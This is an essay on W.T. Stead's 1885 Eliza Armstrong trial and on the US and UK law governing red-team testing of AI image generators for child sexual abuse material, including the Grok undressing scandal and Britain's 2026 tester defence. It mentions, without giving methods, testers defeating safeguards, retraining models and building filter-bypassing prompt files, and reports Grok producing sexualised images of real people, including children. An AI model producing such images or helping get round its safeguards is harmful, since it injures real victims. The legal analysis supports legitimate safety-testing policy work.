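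This suggests a better argument for Stead than an appeal to his good intentions. He wanted to prove that parents sold their daughters. A girl whom Jarrett had obtained by a trick would have been no use to him, so his aim was evidence that he believed in the sale. He came close to saying this in his opening speech, when he claimed that his object "destroys the very hypothesis upon which the prosecution is based". Lopes told him he was straying from the issue.

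On Bramwell's view of the law, the argument was relevant, because Stead lacked the mental element if he honestly believed that Eliza's father had consented. Yet Lopes asked the jury only whether the father had consented, not whether Stead believed he had. The jury seem to have found this question incomplete. According to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Stead Found Guilty*, a report from the day of the verdict, the foreman asked whether the jury could distinguish Stead's criminal liability from Jarrett's if they concluded that she had disobeyed his instructions. The jury then convicted both.

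A modern appeal lawyer would probably raise this, but it is doubtful that a fuller direction would have saved Stead. Bramwell's remark about consent was not needed to decide Prince's case, and Blackburn's group expressly left open how far an honest mistake about such things might be an excuse. Stead's belief also concerned the wrong parent. Webster, in *Sir Richard Webster's Closing Statement*, told the jury that Stead had, without any evidence, thought of the father as a drunken lout. Someone who dismisses a father like that has not necessarily formed any belief about what the father has agreed to. Even Brett, the most lenient of the judges in *Prince*, thought a person who does not care to find out the facts takes the risk of being wrong.

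The advice Stead got from his solicitor, Shaen, would have been sensible if the charge had depended on an evil purpose. But the charge under section 55 depended on whether the parents agreed and, at most, on whether Stead believed they did, and the Archbishop of Canterbury knew nothing about either. Shaen may have been right about the plan as Stead described it, since a girl whose parents both knowingly hand her over does not leave against their will, but he would have done better to tell Stead to speak to the father.

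Stead could not claim a lawful excuse either. Denman's examples in *Prince* were a court's authority, a legal warrant, and action to prevent illegal violence. Nobody has shown that Eliza was in danger of ruin before Jarrett came looking for a girl to buy, although Stead told the jury he had believed he was "standing between her and ruin".

### The verdict on the abduction

The jury convicted Stead and Jarrett of taking Eliza against her father's will and acquitted Booth and Jacques. The Spectator reported that the jurors could not agree on whether Jarrett had obtained Eliza by pretending to want a servant, but agreed that Eliza's mother had not consented to her going for immoral purposes.

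These answers are compatible. Some jurors may have thought that Jarrett hinted at something disreputable, or that Mrs Armstrong asked few questions, without believing that she sold her daughter. The answers also mean that the father's lack of consent was enough to convict Stead, without Lopes's ruling on fraud.

Lopes told Stead at sentencing that his experiment had "absolutely and entirely failed", because the jury had found that nobody bought Eliza for immoral purposes. That was a fair judgement of this purchase, since the only evidence of a sale was Jarrett's word. The Times went much further and rejoiced that a "test case" had disproved the charge that the English poor sold their children, though one failed purchase could not disprove it.

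The prosecution accused Booth and Jacques of helping or encouraging the abduction. Lopes agreed with Jacques's acquittal because, on the evidence, Jacques neither knew nor had reasonable means of knowing that the parents had not consented. So belief about consent did matter, at least for a helper. Booth's acquittal probably had a similar basis. The charge was about the taking, and his worst conduct, refusing to hand Eliza over when her mother came to him in August, happened two months later.

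Stead later claimed that Charles Armstrong was not Eliza's legal father. If true, this would have undermined the charge, which named Armstrong as her father. The prosecution could have reworded the charge around Mrs Armstrong, because section 55 also protected mothers and anyone else with lawful care of a girl. But Mrs Armstrong had allowed Eliza to go with Jarrett, so Webster would have needed to show that fraud annulled her consent, and this jury had failed to agree about the fraud. Stead's claim might therefore have mattered a good deal if he had raised and proved it in time. At the trial, his side admitted that Eliza was in her father's possession.

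### The indecent assault

That claim would not have affected Stead's other conviction. On Tuesday 10 November he, Jarrett, Jacques and Mourez faced a second, much shorter trial for indecent assault, over Mourez's examination of Eliza on 3 June. According to The Spectator, the jury found Mourez guilty of committing the assault and the other three guilty of aiding and abetting her.

The charge over Eliza's examination was in some ways harder to answer than the abduction charge, though lawyers and historians have written far more about the abduction. Eliza had not consented to the examination, and the charge did not depend on what Mrs Armstrong had agreed to, whether Jarrett lied, or who had the right to custody. The examination was also part of Stead's plan, because obtaining a certificate of virginity was one of the steps he wanted to test.

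### The sentences

Newspapers misreported the sentences. One cable, reprinted in Papers Past's *The Lily Armstrong Case*, reported Stead's sentence as three years. The table follows the judge's words in *Mr. Justice Henry Charles Lopes’ Sentence*.

| Defendant | Abduction | Indecent assault | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stead | Guilty | Guilty (aiding and abetting) | Three months without hard labour |
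| Jarrett | Guilty | Guilty (aiding and abetting) | Six months without hard labour |
| Jacques | Not guilty | Guilty (aiding and abetting) | One month without hard labour |
| Mourez | – | Guilty (committing it) | Six months with hard labour |
| Booth | Not guilty | Cleared at Bow Street | None |

Motive counted only at sentencing. After convicting Stead, the jury had said that he acted from the highest motives, and had urged the government to enforce the new Act properly. Lopes said that he would give effect to their recommendation, and that he could not and should not punish Stead like an abductor with "sordid and sinful motives". He sentenced Stead to three months, an eighth of the maximum for abduction alone.

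Lopes still sentenced Stead to prison. He said that Stead, an educated man, should have known that he could not break the law to promote a supposed good. In Lopes's view, Stead had acted recklessly and against the advice of everyone he consulted (which seems harsh, since Shaen had told him the plan was not a crime). Stead had also chosen an agent whose past he knew, and she deceived him. He had given her money to tempt parents into selling their children, which Lopes thought "no small part of the offence". This last criticism would have applied even if the test had worked, because a buyer who offers a poor family money for a daughter may create the crime he is looking for.

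Jarrett's sentence was twice as long as Stead's. Lopes accepted that she had acted under extreme pressure, but counted it against her that she had misled Stead, her employer. Most of that pressure had come from Stead, so the difference is hard to approve of. But it follows from the jury's finding that there was no sale, because Jarrett was in a position to know this and Stead was not.

Motive counted against Mourez. Lopes said she could have had no good motive. She had taken payment to examine a child brought by strangers, and he feared that she knew or suspected what they wanted the child for. He refused to punish her as an abortionist, because only her fellow defendants had called her one.

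### The argument in the press

The Pall Mall Gazette's *The Press on the Armstrong Case* reprinted what other papers thought of its editor's sentence. The Times wanted imprisonment as a warning to "fanatics of all kinds". The Standard wondered whether anything short of monomania could explain the scheme. The Morning Post complained that Stead, Jarrett and Jacques deserved heavier sentences than Mourez, and reasonably pointed out that she would never have seen Eliza without them. The Daily Chronicle accepted that Stead had directed his enthusiasm "into illegal channels" but hoped that the Queen would shorten his term. It argued that the law had been upheld and that mercy would not set a precedent.

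Before the trial, The Spectator expected Stead to prove his sincerity but thought this would not be enough. It wrote that a stop must be put to "sham crimes" committed to prevent real ones. The Christian World, quoted in Papers Past's *The Pall Mall Gazette Scandal*, compared Stead to an amateur thief who picks pockets to shame the police. It also argued that Jarrett's mission had shown the opposite of what Stead intended, because a woman who knew all the haunts of vice had failed to buy a girl there and resorted to ordinary fraud.

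The pickpocket comparison is good on the legal point, but it leaves out that Stead's test at least addressed a disputed question. People in 1885 still disagreed about whether brothels bought unwilling girls, while everyone already knew that pickpockets existed, so another theft would have proved nothing.

The publicity also drew criticism. Mr Justice Stephen told a grand jury in Norwich that cases of indecent assault on little girls had risen, and he feared that the publicity was to blame. He compared the campaigners to people who open a sewer to show how dangerous the gas is. He had no direct evidence that the publicity had caused the rise, and parents who had read about such crimes may simply have become more willing to report them.

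### The rule since 1885

Courts have kept to Lopes's view of motive, even for people with far more official backing than Stead. In the Privy Council's *Yip Chiu-Cheung v The Queen* (1994), an appeal from Hong Kong, an undercover agent named Needham had agreed with a drug dealer to carry heroin from Hong Kong to Australia. Needham was trying to break up a drug ring, and the Hong Kong police knew of the plan. A conspiracy needs at least two guilty people, and the dealer argued that he had nobody to conspire with because the agent was only pretending to be a criminal.

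The Privy Council rejected this. Lord Griffiths said that Needham had acted courageously and "with the best of motives", but he intended to take heroin through customs without a licence, and that was the offence. Police acquiescence made no difference, because the Crown could not authorise a crime. Needham was therefore a conspirator in law, and he was protected because the authorities had no wish to prosecute him. In 2021 Parliament gave certain public bodies, but not newspaper editors, a power to authorise crimes by undercover sources.

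The law on mistaken belief has changed much more. In *B. (A Minor) v DPP* (2000), prosecutors charged a boy of fifteen with inciting a child under fourteen to gross indecency after he repeatedly propositioned a girl of thirteen on a bus. He said he believed she was older, which would not have helped him under the approach in *Prince*. The House of Lords held that courts must presume a mental element for every part of an offence, including the child's age, unless Parliament has excluded it expressly or by necessary implication. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Interactive key cases*, the implication must be "compellingly clear".

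A year later the same court applied this to indecent assault, the offence behind Stead's second conviction. According to the Law Gazette, the accused in *R v K* was a man of 26 who said a girl of fourteen had told him she was sixteen. The Lords held that an honest belief that she was sixteen entitled him to an acquittal. LCCSA's *R v K* (2001), a note from a London solicitors' association, records that the belief did not have to be reasonable. Parliament tightened the law in 2003, and for many sexual offences against children of thirteen to fifteen, a mistake about age now helps the accused only if it was reasonable.

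Neither decision would have helped Stead on age, because he chose Eliza for being thirteen, but both would have helped with his belief that she had been sold. If courts presume that the accused must know every fact that makes his conduct criminal, an honest belief that the parents had consented should be a defence to a charge like the one under section 55, even if it was foolish to trust Jarrett. A judge would at least have to put the question of Stead's belief to the jury. Stead would still need to have believed that the father consented, and neither case makes a good motive a defence.

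### Would an English jury convict him now?

The Sexual Offences Act 1956 replaced section 55 with a similar offence for people who acted "without lawful authority or excuse", and Parliament later repealed that too. The main offence for a stranger who takes a child under sixteen is now in the Child Abduction Act 1984 and carries up to seven years in prison.

The modern offence applies only if the taker has no lawful authority or "reasonable excuse". Stead's lawyers could argue that exposing the trade in girls was a reasonable excuse, and a sympathetic jury might accept that for the first day, but it would be harder to accept for the other eighty-one days. The 1984 Act covers detaining a child as well as taking her, so his belief that she had been sold would protect him only until he learned that her mother wanted her back. For the same reason, Booth would be at greater legal risk today than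 he was in 1885.

The examination would also be a serious problem for Stead, who had arranged it. If a jury regarded it as sexual, Eliza's consent would be irrelevant because she was thirteen. Stead could say that he wanted a certificate and had no sexual interest, but that is again an argument about motive, and Mourez's examination was intimate whatever Stead's reason for arranging it.

Under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidelines for media cases, prosecutors deciding whether to charge Stead would count his motive and the public importance of the subject in his favour. Eliza's age, her distress and the injury to her parents would count heavily against him, as would the fact that he could lawfully have printed his interviews without involving her. Prosecutors would probably charge him, and they would have a good chance of convicting him for Eliza's examination and her weeks in France.

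## Testing image generators for child abuse material under US law

Stead stopped short of the crime he wanted to expose, but someone who tests whether an AI image generator will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) cannot stop short in the same way. If the safeguards fail, she will have an illegal image that she requested. Few other tests of AI systems resemble Stead's so closely, because a chatbot whose safeguards fail usually produces only text that is lawful to possess.

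A red-teamer has one advantage over Stead, because his test needed a real girl, while a generated image may not show a real person. American courts have treated that difference as very important, though mostly in cases that did not involve testing.

### What federal law prohibits

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, explains in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024) that two federal statutes matter most for AI images. She has also led calls to change the law for testers.

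Section 2252A of the federal criminal code prohibits knowingly possessing, receiving or distributing "child pornography", the older legal term for CSAM. Section 1466A, an obscenity law, covers pictures of any kind, including cartoons, and also prohibits producing them. It applies even if the child does not exist, but the picture must be obscene. Under a 1973 Supreme Court test, a work is obscene if, as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

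| What the picture shows | Main statute | Must prosecutors prove obscenity? |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable real child, in an altered or generated image | Section 2252A | No |
| A realistic child who does not exist | Either | Not under the wording of section 2252A, but the Constitution probably requires it |
| A child in a drawing or cartoon | Section 1466A | Yes |

Prosecutors have usually preferred section 2252A. In December 2023 Pfefferkorn found 7,475 court decisions citing it and only 138 citing section 1466A, perhaps because obscenity is harder to prove. But prosecutors do use section 1466A, the obscenity law. In *Seaton v. United States* (2026), a petition to the Supreme Court, the lawyers Hall and Carpenter challenged a client's conviction over a hand-drawn cartoon. According to the Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man* (2026), a jury took about fifty minutes to convict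 a man who had, among other things, used an AI image site to make obscene pictures of female celebrities as children.

A tester often cannot know beforehand which row of the table her image will fall into. The generated face may turn out to be a real child's. Pfefferkorn also thinks Congress can ban an image if the model's training data included photographs of real abuse, and the tester may be unable to find out whether it did.

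Prosecutors can easily prove the mental element. They must show that the tester knew the picture was sexually explicit and showed a minor, and she would normally know both because she typed the request. Both statutes also punish attempts, so she could still be liable if the generator refuses. Receiving or distributing CSAM, or producing an obscene image under section 1466A, carries a minimum sentence of five years.

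### The defences Congress has provided

Neither statute has an exception for research, journalism or product testing. The existing defences are narrow, and Congress wrote them for other situations.

One defence protects a person who possessed fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. It could protect a tester who gets a single illegal picture by accident, but not one who runs thousands of requests and keeps the results to study them. The defence covers only possession, so prosecutors could still charge a tester with producing or receiving the same picture.

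Section 2252A has another defence, for pictures made without using a real child. The accused has to prove this, and it is unclear how a court would apply the defence to a model trained on photographs of real children. The defence does not cover altered pictures of an identifiable child or charges under section 1466A. So a tester who made a wholly synthetic image might have a defence under section 2252A and still face five years in prison under section 1466A.

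### The reporter who traded pictures

The nearest precedent on motive is the case of the journalist Larry Matthews, which involved photographs of real children. Matthews had won a Peabody Award for a radio documentary, and in 1995 he produced a three-part series on online CSAM for a Washington station. While researching it, he contacted the FBI, partly to report a woman who had offered him her two children for prostitution. He left the station the next year and, by his own account, kept investigating as a freelancer.

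According to Judge Motz's opinion in *United States v. Matthews* (2000), the FBI counted about 160 illegal photographs that Matthews had sent or received. Matthews said that traders would not talk to him unless he sent them pictures to show that he was not a police officer. He also had sexual conversations online with people who said they were girls. Many were FBI agents, and he claimed that he knew this and was studying their methods.

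Matthews had little evidence of a journalistic purpose. When agents searched his home in December 1996, they found working papers on other subjects but no notes on this one. He said he had given seven or eight pages of notes to a previous lawyer, but he could not produce them. When an FBI agent had met him that September to discuss his earlier tips, he had not mentioned that he was now trading pictures himself.

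A grand jury indicted him on fifteen counts. The trial judge would not let him tell the jury why he had traded the pictures, ruling that his reason was no defence. With nothing left to argue, he pleaded guilty to two counts and kept his right to appeal.

On appeal he argued first that the First Amendment's guarantee of freedom of speech and the press protected the use of CSAM for genuine journalism. He relied on *New York v. Ferber* (1982), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on distributing CSAM but accepted that the ban might go too far in a few cases, such as pictures in medical textbooks. Justice John Paul Stevens went further, writing that showing such material to a group of research scientists could not be a crime.

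The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four other states, unanimously rejected this. Motz conceded that letting a jury decide had "visceral appeal". But no other justice had joined Stevens's opinion, and she could find no court that had explicitly held that a good use made CSAM lawful. She read the Supreme Court as focusing on the pictures themselves and the harm they did to the children in them, which is not reduced by a person's reasons for trading them.

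Matthews also argued that the Constitution required proof of a bad motive. The court replied that Congress had chosen the word "knowingly" and that Matthews knew what he was sending. It relied on its earlier decision about Fuller, the mayor of a small town, who admitted selling crack cocaine but said he was investigating theft and drug use at a convenience store. Lopes applied the same rule to Stead, but Matthews had even less room to defend himself, because Stead's jury at least heard his reasons.

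Motive could still have reduced the sentence. The trial judge said he would have gone below the usual range if Matthews had convinced him that he traded the pictures solely for an article, but Matthews did not, and the judge imposed eighteen months. Matthews entered a minimum-security prison camp on 20 November 2000, and National Public Radio did not renew his temporary post, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Journalist reports to prison to begin sentence for child porn trafficking* (2000). Stead had arranged for an archbishop to vouch for his purpose, and a similar witness might have helped Matthews at sentencing. It would help less now, because Congress introduced the five-year minimum in 2003.

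Calvert argued in the Kentucky Law Journal that prosecuting Matthews did not serve the purpose of the law and that he should have had a legitimate-use defence. Two trial courts in other parts of the country had been willing to hear similar defences from a psychiatrist and an academic researcher. But those were decisions of single judges, and the facts weakened Matthews's case. He had sent photographs of abused children to people who wanted them, which adds to the harm whatever the sender hopes to learn.

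### Pictures of children who do not exist

That reasoning depends on the picture showing a real child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a 1996 law that extended the ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor. The Court objected that this provision covered images that were not obscene and were made without harming a child.

The government had argued that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children, that the images encouraged abuse and sustained the market for real photographs, and that they made it harder to prosecute people over real photographs. The court rejected each argument. It found only a remote connection between the images and later abuse. In response to the market argument, it said that few people would risk prison to make real photographs if virtual images were a perfect substitute.

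Congress responded in 2003 by replacing "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from", though Pfefferkorn sees little difference between the two. It also passed section 1466A against obscene depictions, because obscenity lacks constitutional protection whether or not a real child is involved.

The first major appeal about AI images and section 1466A concerned Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. Prosecutors say he used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can run on a personal computer, to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children, and that he sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a child under sixteen. The government conceded that none of the images showed a real child.

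On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled that Steven Anderegg could not face the possession charge. The opinion, available from LAW.co as *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), follows *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. The government repeated the arguments it made in 2002 and said that AI had made them stronger. The judges also had misgivings about applying the old cases to new technology, but said that only the Supreme Court could overrule those cases. Two of the three judges added that they would welcome the Court's guidance.

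The ruling gives testers limited protection. The charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images remain, and a tester who gets a generator to make an illegal picture has arguably produced it. The protection also applies only in the home, which excludes an employee in a company's office or a student in a university laboratory. If the generator runs on somebody else's servers, the picture reaches the tester over the internet, which prosecutors could treat as receiving it.

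Section 1466A does give a tester one argument that Matthews lacked. A work with serious scientific value is not obscene, so she could say that her picture was part of a scientific study. But relying on this would be risky, because the obscenity test concerns the value of the work itself, and one generated picture has very little scientific value apart from the use she makes of it.

### What companies do instead

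Most companies that test for this risk do it indirectly. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from an industry body, says that testers may use lawful content and lawful stand-ins for illegal content. Testers infer from how the system handles the stand-ins how it would handle illegal content.

Thorn, a charity that builds technology against child abuse, believes that a model able to depict both children and naked adults can combine the two, as Mithani reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). A developer can check for each ability separately without breaking the law, and can try to remove one by filtering the training data.

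This inference is unreliable. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model whose makers had filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children. The researchers could still get the model to combine that concept with another, producing a picture of a child wearing glasses. So a model may still be dangerous after its developer has cleaned the training data. Testers also learn little from stand-ins about a filter that blocks illegal requests, since a lawful request may never trigger it.

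Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote a Stanford report on AI-generated CSAM in July 2025, told Mithani that testers work with "one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. The restriction also slows testers down, because Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are legally allowed to store and review CSAM when one of Thorn's own models performs badly. Thorn's David Rust-Smith said his team would do more testing itself if it knew which parts were legally risky.

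Few companies discuss this testing publicly, so it is hard to tell how much they do. Meta, Microsoft and others promised in 2024 to follow Thorn's principles, which include red teaming for CSAM. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how.

Even lawful testing can produce an illegal image by accident. The Technology Coalition says companies must then report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. The Coalition has written a standard form that companies can use to explain that the report comes from a test and that there is no ordinary suspect or victim. The form is sensible, but it cannot give anyone immunity.

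### The Grok scandal

On Christmas Eve 2025 Elon Musk announced that Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, could now edit images. Users of X, his social network, began uploading photographs of real people and asking Grok to undress them, for example by changing their clothes to a skimpy or transparent bikini (DiResta and Szóka, 2026, *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*). *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, from the US National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), gives an estimate of three million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of them of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding safeguards.

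Pfefferkorn (2026) responded on 12 January in the New York Times with *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*. She blamed both the companies, for failing to prevent such images, and the law. In a passage quoted in the Pixel Envy blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she wrote that current laws do not adequately protect well-meaning testers or distinguish them from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing. She called on Congress to hold hearings and create a federal safe harbour.

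The scandal is weaker evidence for that proposal than it first appears, because xAI could have found the flaw with a legal test. Grok undressed people when users asked, which xAI could have discovered using photographs of consenting adults. Pixel Envy agreed with Pfefferkorn about the law but doubted that xAI was much interested in making Grok safer. Pfefferkorn's argument is stronger for companies that have already fixed the obvious failures and want to know whether a determined offender could still get past their safeguards.

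### Arkansas and Congress

Some states have already acted, including Arkansas, whose law on possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing, according to Mithani. The exception protects a tester only from prosecution under Arkansas law. State and federal criminal law are separate, so a state legislature cannot create a defence to a federal crime, even if the whole test takes place in that state. Any records a tester keeps to prove that she was testing could also help federal prosecutors prove that she knew what she was making.

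Such exceptions still seem to be unusual. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) cites a count of 45 states with laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025, and proposes that states add a safe harbour for good-faith safety research and red teaming. It also proposes making clear that deliberately asking a generator for CSAM is a crime even when the safeguards block the request. A state that adopted only the second proposal would leave testers worse off, since a test could then be an offence even if the generator produced no CSAM.

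At the federal level, Pfefferkorn would prefer a short, narrow statute. She told Mithani that the Department of Justice could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute, as it did for security researchers in 2022, or that the president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw it. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, though these would be hard to extend to the whole industry.

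No such statute appears to have passed by December 2026, and the main bills deal with other things. The U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Mark Warner, would stop federal agencies from using image generators that fail certain standards on CSAM. It would also have NIST set performance benchmarks and run a voluntary test programme for vendors, but it would not give anyone immunity for running the tests.

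Warner's bill could create a new risk for independent testers. It would prohibit offering the public a tool designed and promoted mainly to get round safeguards against CSAM, and a developer whose safeguards were defeated could claim $50,000. The bill has no exception for research, so a tester who published her attack software would have to be careful how she described it.

A bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim would protect companies that follow new guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. But it addresses illegal material in training data, not the creation of new images. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists another bill, H.R. 1283, which would prohibit child pornography produced with AI and was still at the first stage in June.

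Part of the difficulty is political. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress see a safe harbour as a favour to large technology companies that deserve punishment. Their view is understandable after Grok, but under current law a careless company has a respectable excuse for not testing.

### Impostors and victims

Opponents of a safe harbour worry that offenders would pose as testers. After *Ferber*, Congress heard a similar concern about an exception for works of serious value, which it considered but left out. A Justice Department official called the exception an appealing loophole for pornographers, and a postal inspector added that his investigations had turned up clergymen, teachers, psychologists and journalists.

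Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a particular company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, because an offender would first have to get a job or a contract. It would also exclude independent testers, including anyone who wanted to examine the model of a company that had no interest in testing it. If xAI had no interest in testing Grok, this kind of safe harbour would have changed nothing. Britain has a statutory defence for testers whom the government authorises, so the company need not be the one that chooses them. Matthews would have gone to prison under either system, because he worked alone and without anyone's permission.

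A more fundamental objection is that making the picture may itself be harmful. It is strongest when the picture shows a real child, who has an interest in nobody making it, even in a locked laboratory. The objection is also serious if the model was trained on photographs of abuse, because the output may reproduce features of a victim's face or body. In 2002 the Supreme Court took the view that making an image of a wholly invented child creates no victim.

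Much of the evidence of harm concerns what people do with such images after they are made. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a review of the known and potential harms, cites a finding that 11% of financial sexual extortion reports with identifiable tactics involved threats using fabricated sexual images of the child. A tester who destroys her images at once makes no such threats, but if she keeps a large collection, someone could steal it.

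Lawmakers could answer much of this objection by forbidding testers to use photographs of real children, limiting the number of images and requiring secure deletion. They could also require testers to try a lawful test first wherever one would answer the question. Real victims would still face some risk when a model's training data are unknown, as they are for many of the models that offenders prefer. Testing those models directly is also the hardest to justify on practical grounds, because their makers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

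## The UK defence for authorised testers

The British government has already accepted the argument that Pfefferkorn is still putting to Congress. On 12 November 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, justified late amendments to the bill in the *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. It wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether an AI could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who had not consented, or faced significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

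A tester in Britain also has no defence on the ground that the child in her image does not exist. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, however they were made. British courts have no First Amendment they could use to narrow the offence.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law at the end of April that year. Sections 111 and 112 deal with testing, and the United States has no federal equivalent.

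### What section 111 does

Section 111 lets the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, make regulations that give a defence to people the Secretary of State has authorised to carry out "technology testing activities". The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it creates no defence by itself, so testers' legal protection did not change when it took effect.

Before anyone can use the defence, ministers must draft regulations and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. The Secretary of State then chooses the testers, and Parliament has no say in the choice. The original bill gave Parliament more control. It allowed only the Secretary of State, or someone named in the regulations, to run tests, and only on tools suspected of being built to create child abuse images. Amendments extended the power to ordinary AI models and to illegal images of adults, and let ministers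 choose testers without naming them in the regulations.

The Act does not specify what sort of person may apply, so a company, a charity or a university could qualify. According to the Home Office memorandum, ministers could also authorise officials in their own departments. The Act does not require the developer's agreement, so a minister could authorise a charity to test a company's product against the company's wishes.

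But the developer would not have to cooperate. The defence covers only the criminal offences listed in section 112, which do not include unauthorised access under the Computer Misuse Act. It does not cover breach of contract either, so the developer could still close the charity's account for breaking its terms of service.

A "technology testing activity" is anything done in the course of testing technology, or in connection with it, for either of two purposes. One is to investigate whether someone made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, as when an analyst examines a suspicious model found on an offenders' forum. The other is to test whether the technology can be used to create such material, which is ordinary red teaming. The words "in connection with" probably cover storing the results and showing them to a colleague. It is less clear that they cover using the pictures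 to train a filter, because the definition mentions only investigating and testing. A developer would want the regulations to settle this.

The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, let the Secretary of State add others case by case, and allow an authorisation to be varied, suspended or withdrawn. They may set fees to recover the government's costs, which might burden a small charity more than a large developer. They may also make it a crime to break a condition, punishable only by a fine.

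The Home Office wanted this last power in case an authorised tester seriously failed to follow safety conditions. This suggests that such a tester might keep the defence and pay a fine, since without the defence she would face prosecution for the images themselves and the fine would add little. But the Act does not specify this, and the regulations could equally withdraw the defence from anyone who breaks a condition. It is strange to leave this open, because it could determine whether the tester faces a fine or a possible prison sentence.

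### The offences on the list

Section 112 lists twelve provisions for England and Wales, with separate lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland. They include making, distributing and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating a fake intimate image of an adult. The last offence took effect on 6 February 2026 under the Ministry of Justice's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*.

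Some of the listed offences concern words. One is possessing a "paedophile manual", a document with advice about sexually abusing children, which a chatbot could write. Two others are sending grossly offensive or indecent messages over a public network and asking for a fake intimate image of an adult. A tester could conceivably commit one of these offences by typing her request, even if the model refused it, so including them was sensible.

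The list leaves out most of what red-teamers look for, such as malicious code or instructions for weapons. It also leaves out a related offence, created by the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, of making or supplying a tool for fake intimate images of adults. That offence has been in force since 29 June and carries up to three years in prison. An authorised tester who retrained a model to undress people in images would have to rely on the offence's own defences. She could try to prove that she acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or that she took all reasonable steps to stop anyone using the tool without the consent of the person shown.

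The list also omits a new offence covering pornography that shows sex with someone who is, or is pretending to be, under sixteen. That offence has a "legitimate reason" defence. The Secretary of State can add offences to the list by regulations, again with Parliament's approval, and will probably need to.

### Waiting for the regulations

No regulations appear to have been made under section 111 by early December 2026, and no public consultation or authorisation has been found. If so, the companies that the Home Office described in November 2025 as legally blocked are still blocked.

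The Home Office said it left so much to regulations because the people who need authorisation will change over time, and a delay in approving someone new could leave a gap in testing. It also said that AI changes quickly, the safety conditions will be technical, and the underlying crimes are serious enough to need detailed rules. Its final reason was that Scotland and Northern Ireland can change their own laws on obscene images, so the list has to be easy to amend.

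These are good reasons for keeping the technical conditions out of an Act of Parliament, but they are less persuasive on who should be eligible. Whether a university or a newspaper can ever qualify is a political question, and Parliament could have answered it in a sentence. The argument about speed also looks weaker after a year in which the flexible method has apparently produced nothing a tester can use.

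Child-protection groups had a different complaint, that the power permitted testing but did not require it. When ministers announced it, Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed it but said that testing had to be mandatory for developers. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, also wants a requirement. In July 2026 the National Crime Agency (2026), which leads Britain's work against organised crime, published the IWF's view that companies must evaluate and safeguard models before releasing them. The IWF had identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. It has since reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

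These figures show that the problem is growing, but not how much of it testing would prevent. Testing should help less with models that offenders download and retrain than with products that run on a company's servers, where the company can fix a fault for every user at once.

The case for making testing compulsory is that the companies least interested in safety are the least likely to ask for authorisation. Section 111 lets ministers protect willing testers but not compel anyone to test, so a duty to test would need other legislation. The section 111 defence, or something like it, would also have to be working first, since Parliament can hardly require companies to run tests that are still a crime.

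### Possessing the tool

Under section 72 of the same Act, a person who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a "CSA image-generator" could go to prison for up to five years, even if nobody ever uses it. The term means anything, including a program, a service or information in electronic form, that is made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images or for making them easier to create.

The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, published in May 2026, says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse images, for instance by training them on pictures of a particular child. It adds that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". That fits the offence's wording when someone else misuses a developer's general image model, because the developer did not make the model *for* creating such images.

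A red-teamer is in a more awkward position. To test how easily an offender could remove a model's safeguards, she may retrain the model until it produces abuse images, which means she has adapted it for that use. A file of prompts that reliably gets past a filter might also count, as information in electronic form that makes the images easier to create. No court has ruled on this, and a prosecutor might well consider this reading of the law too broad.

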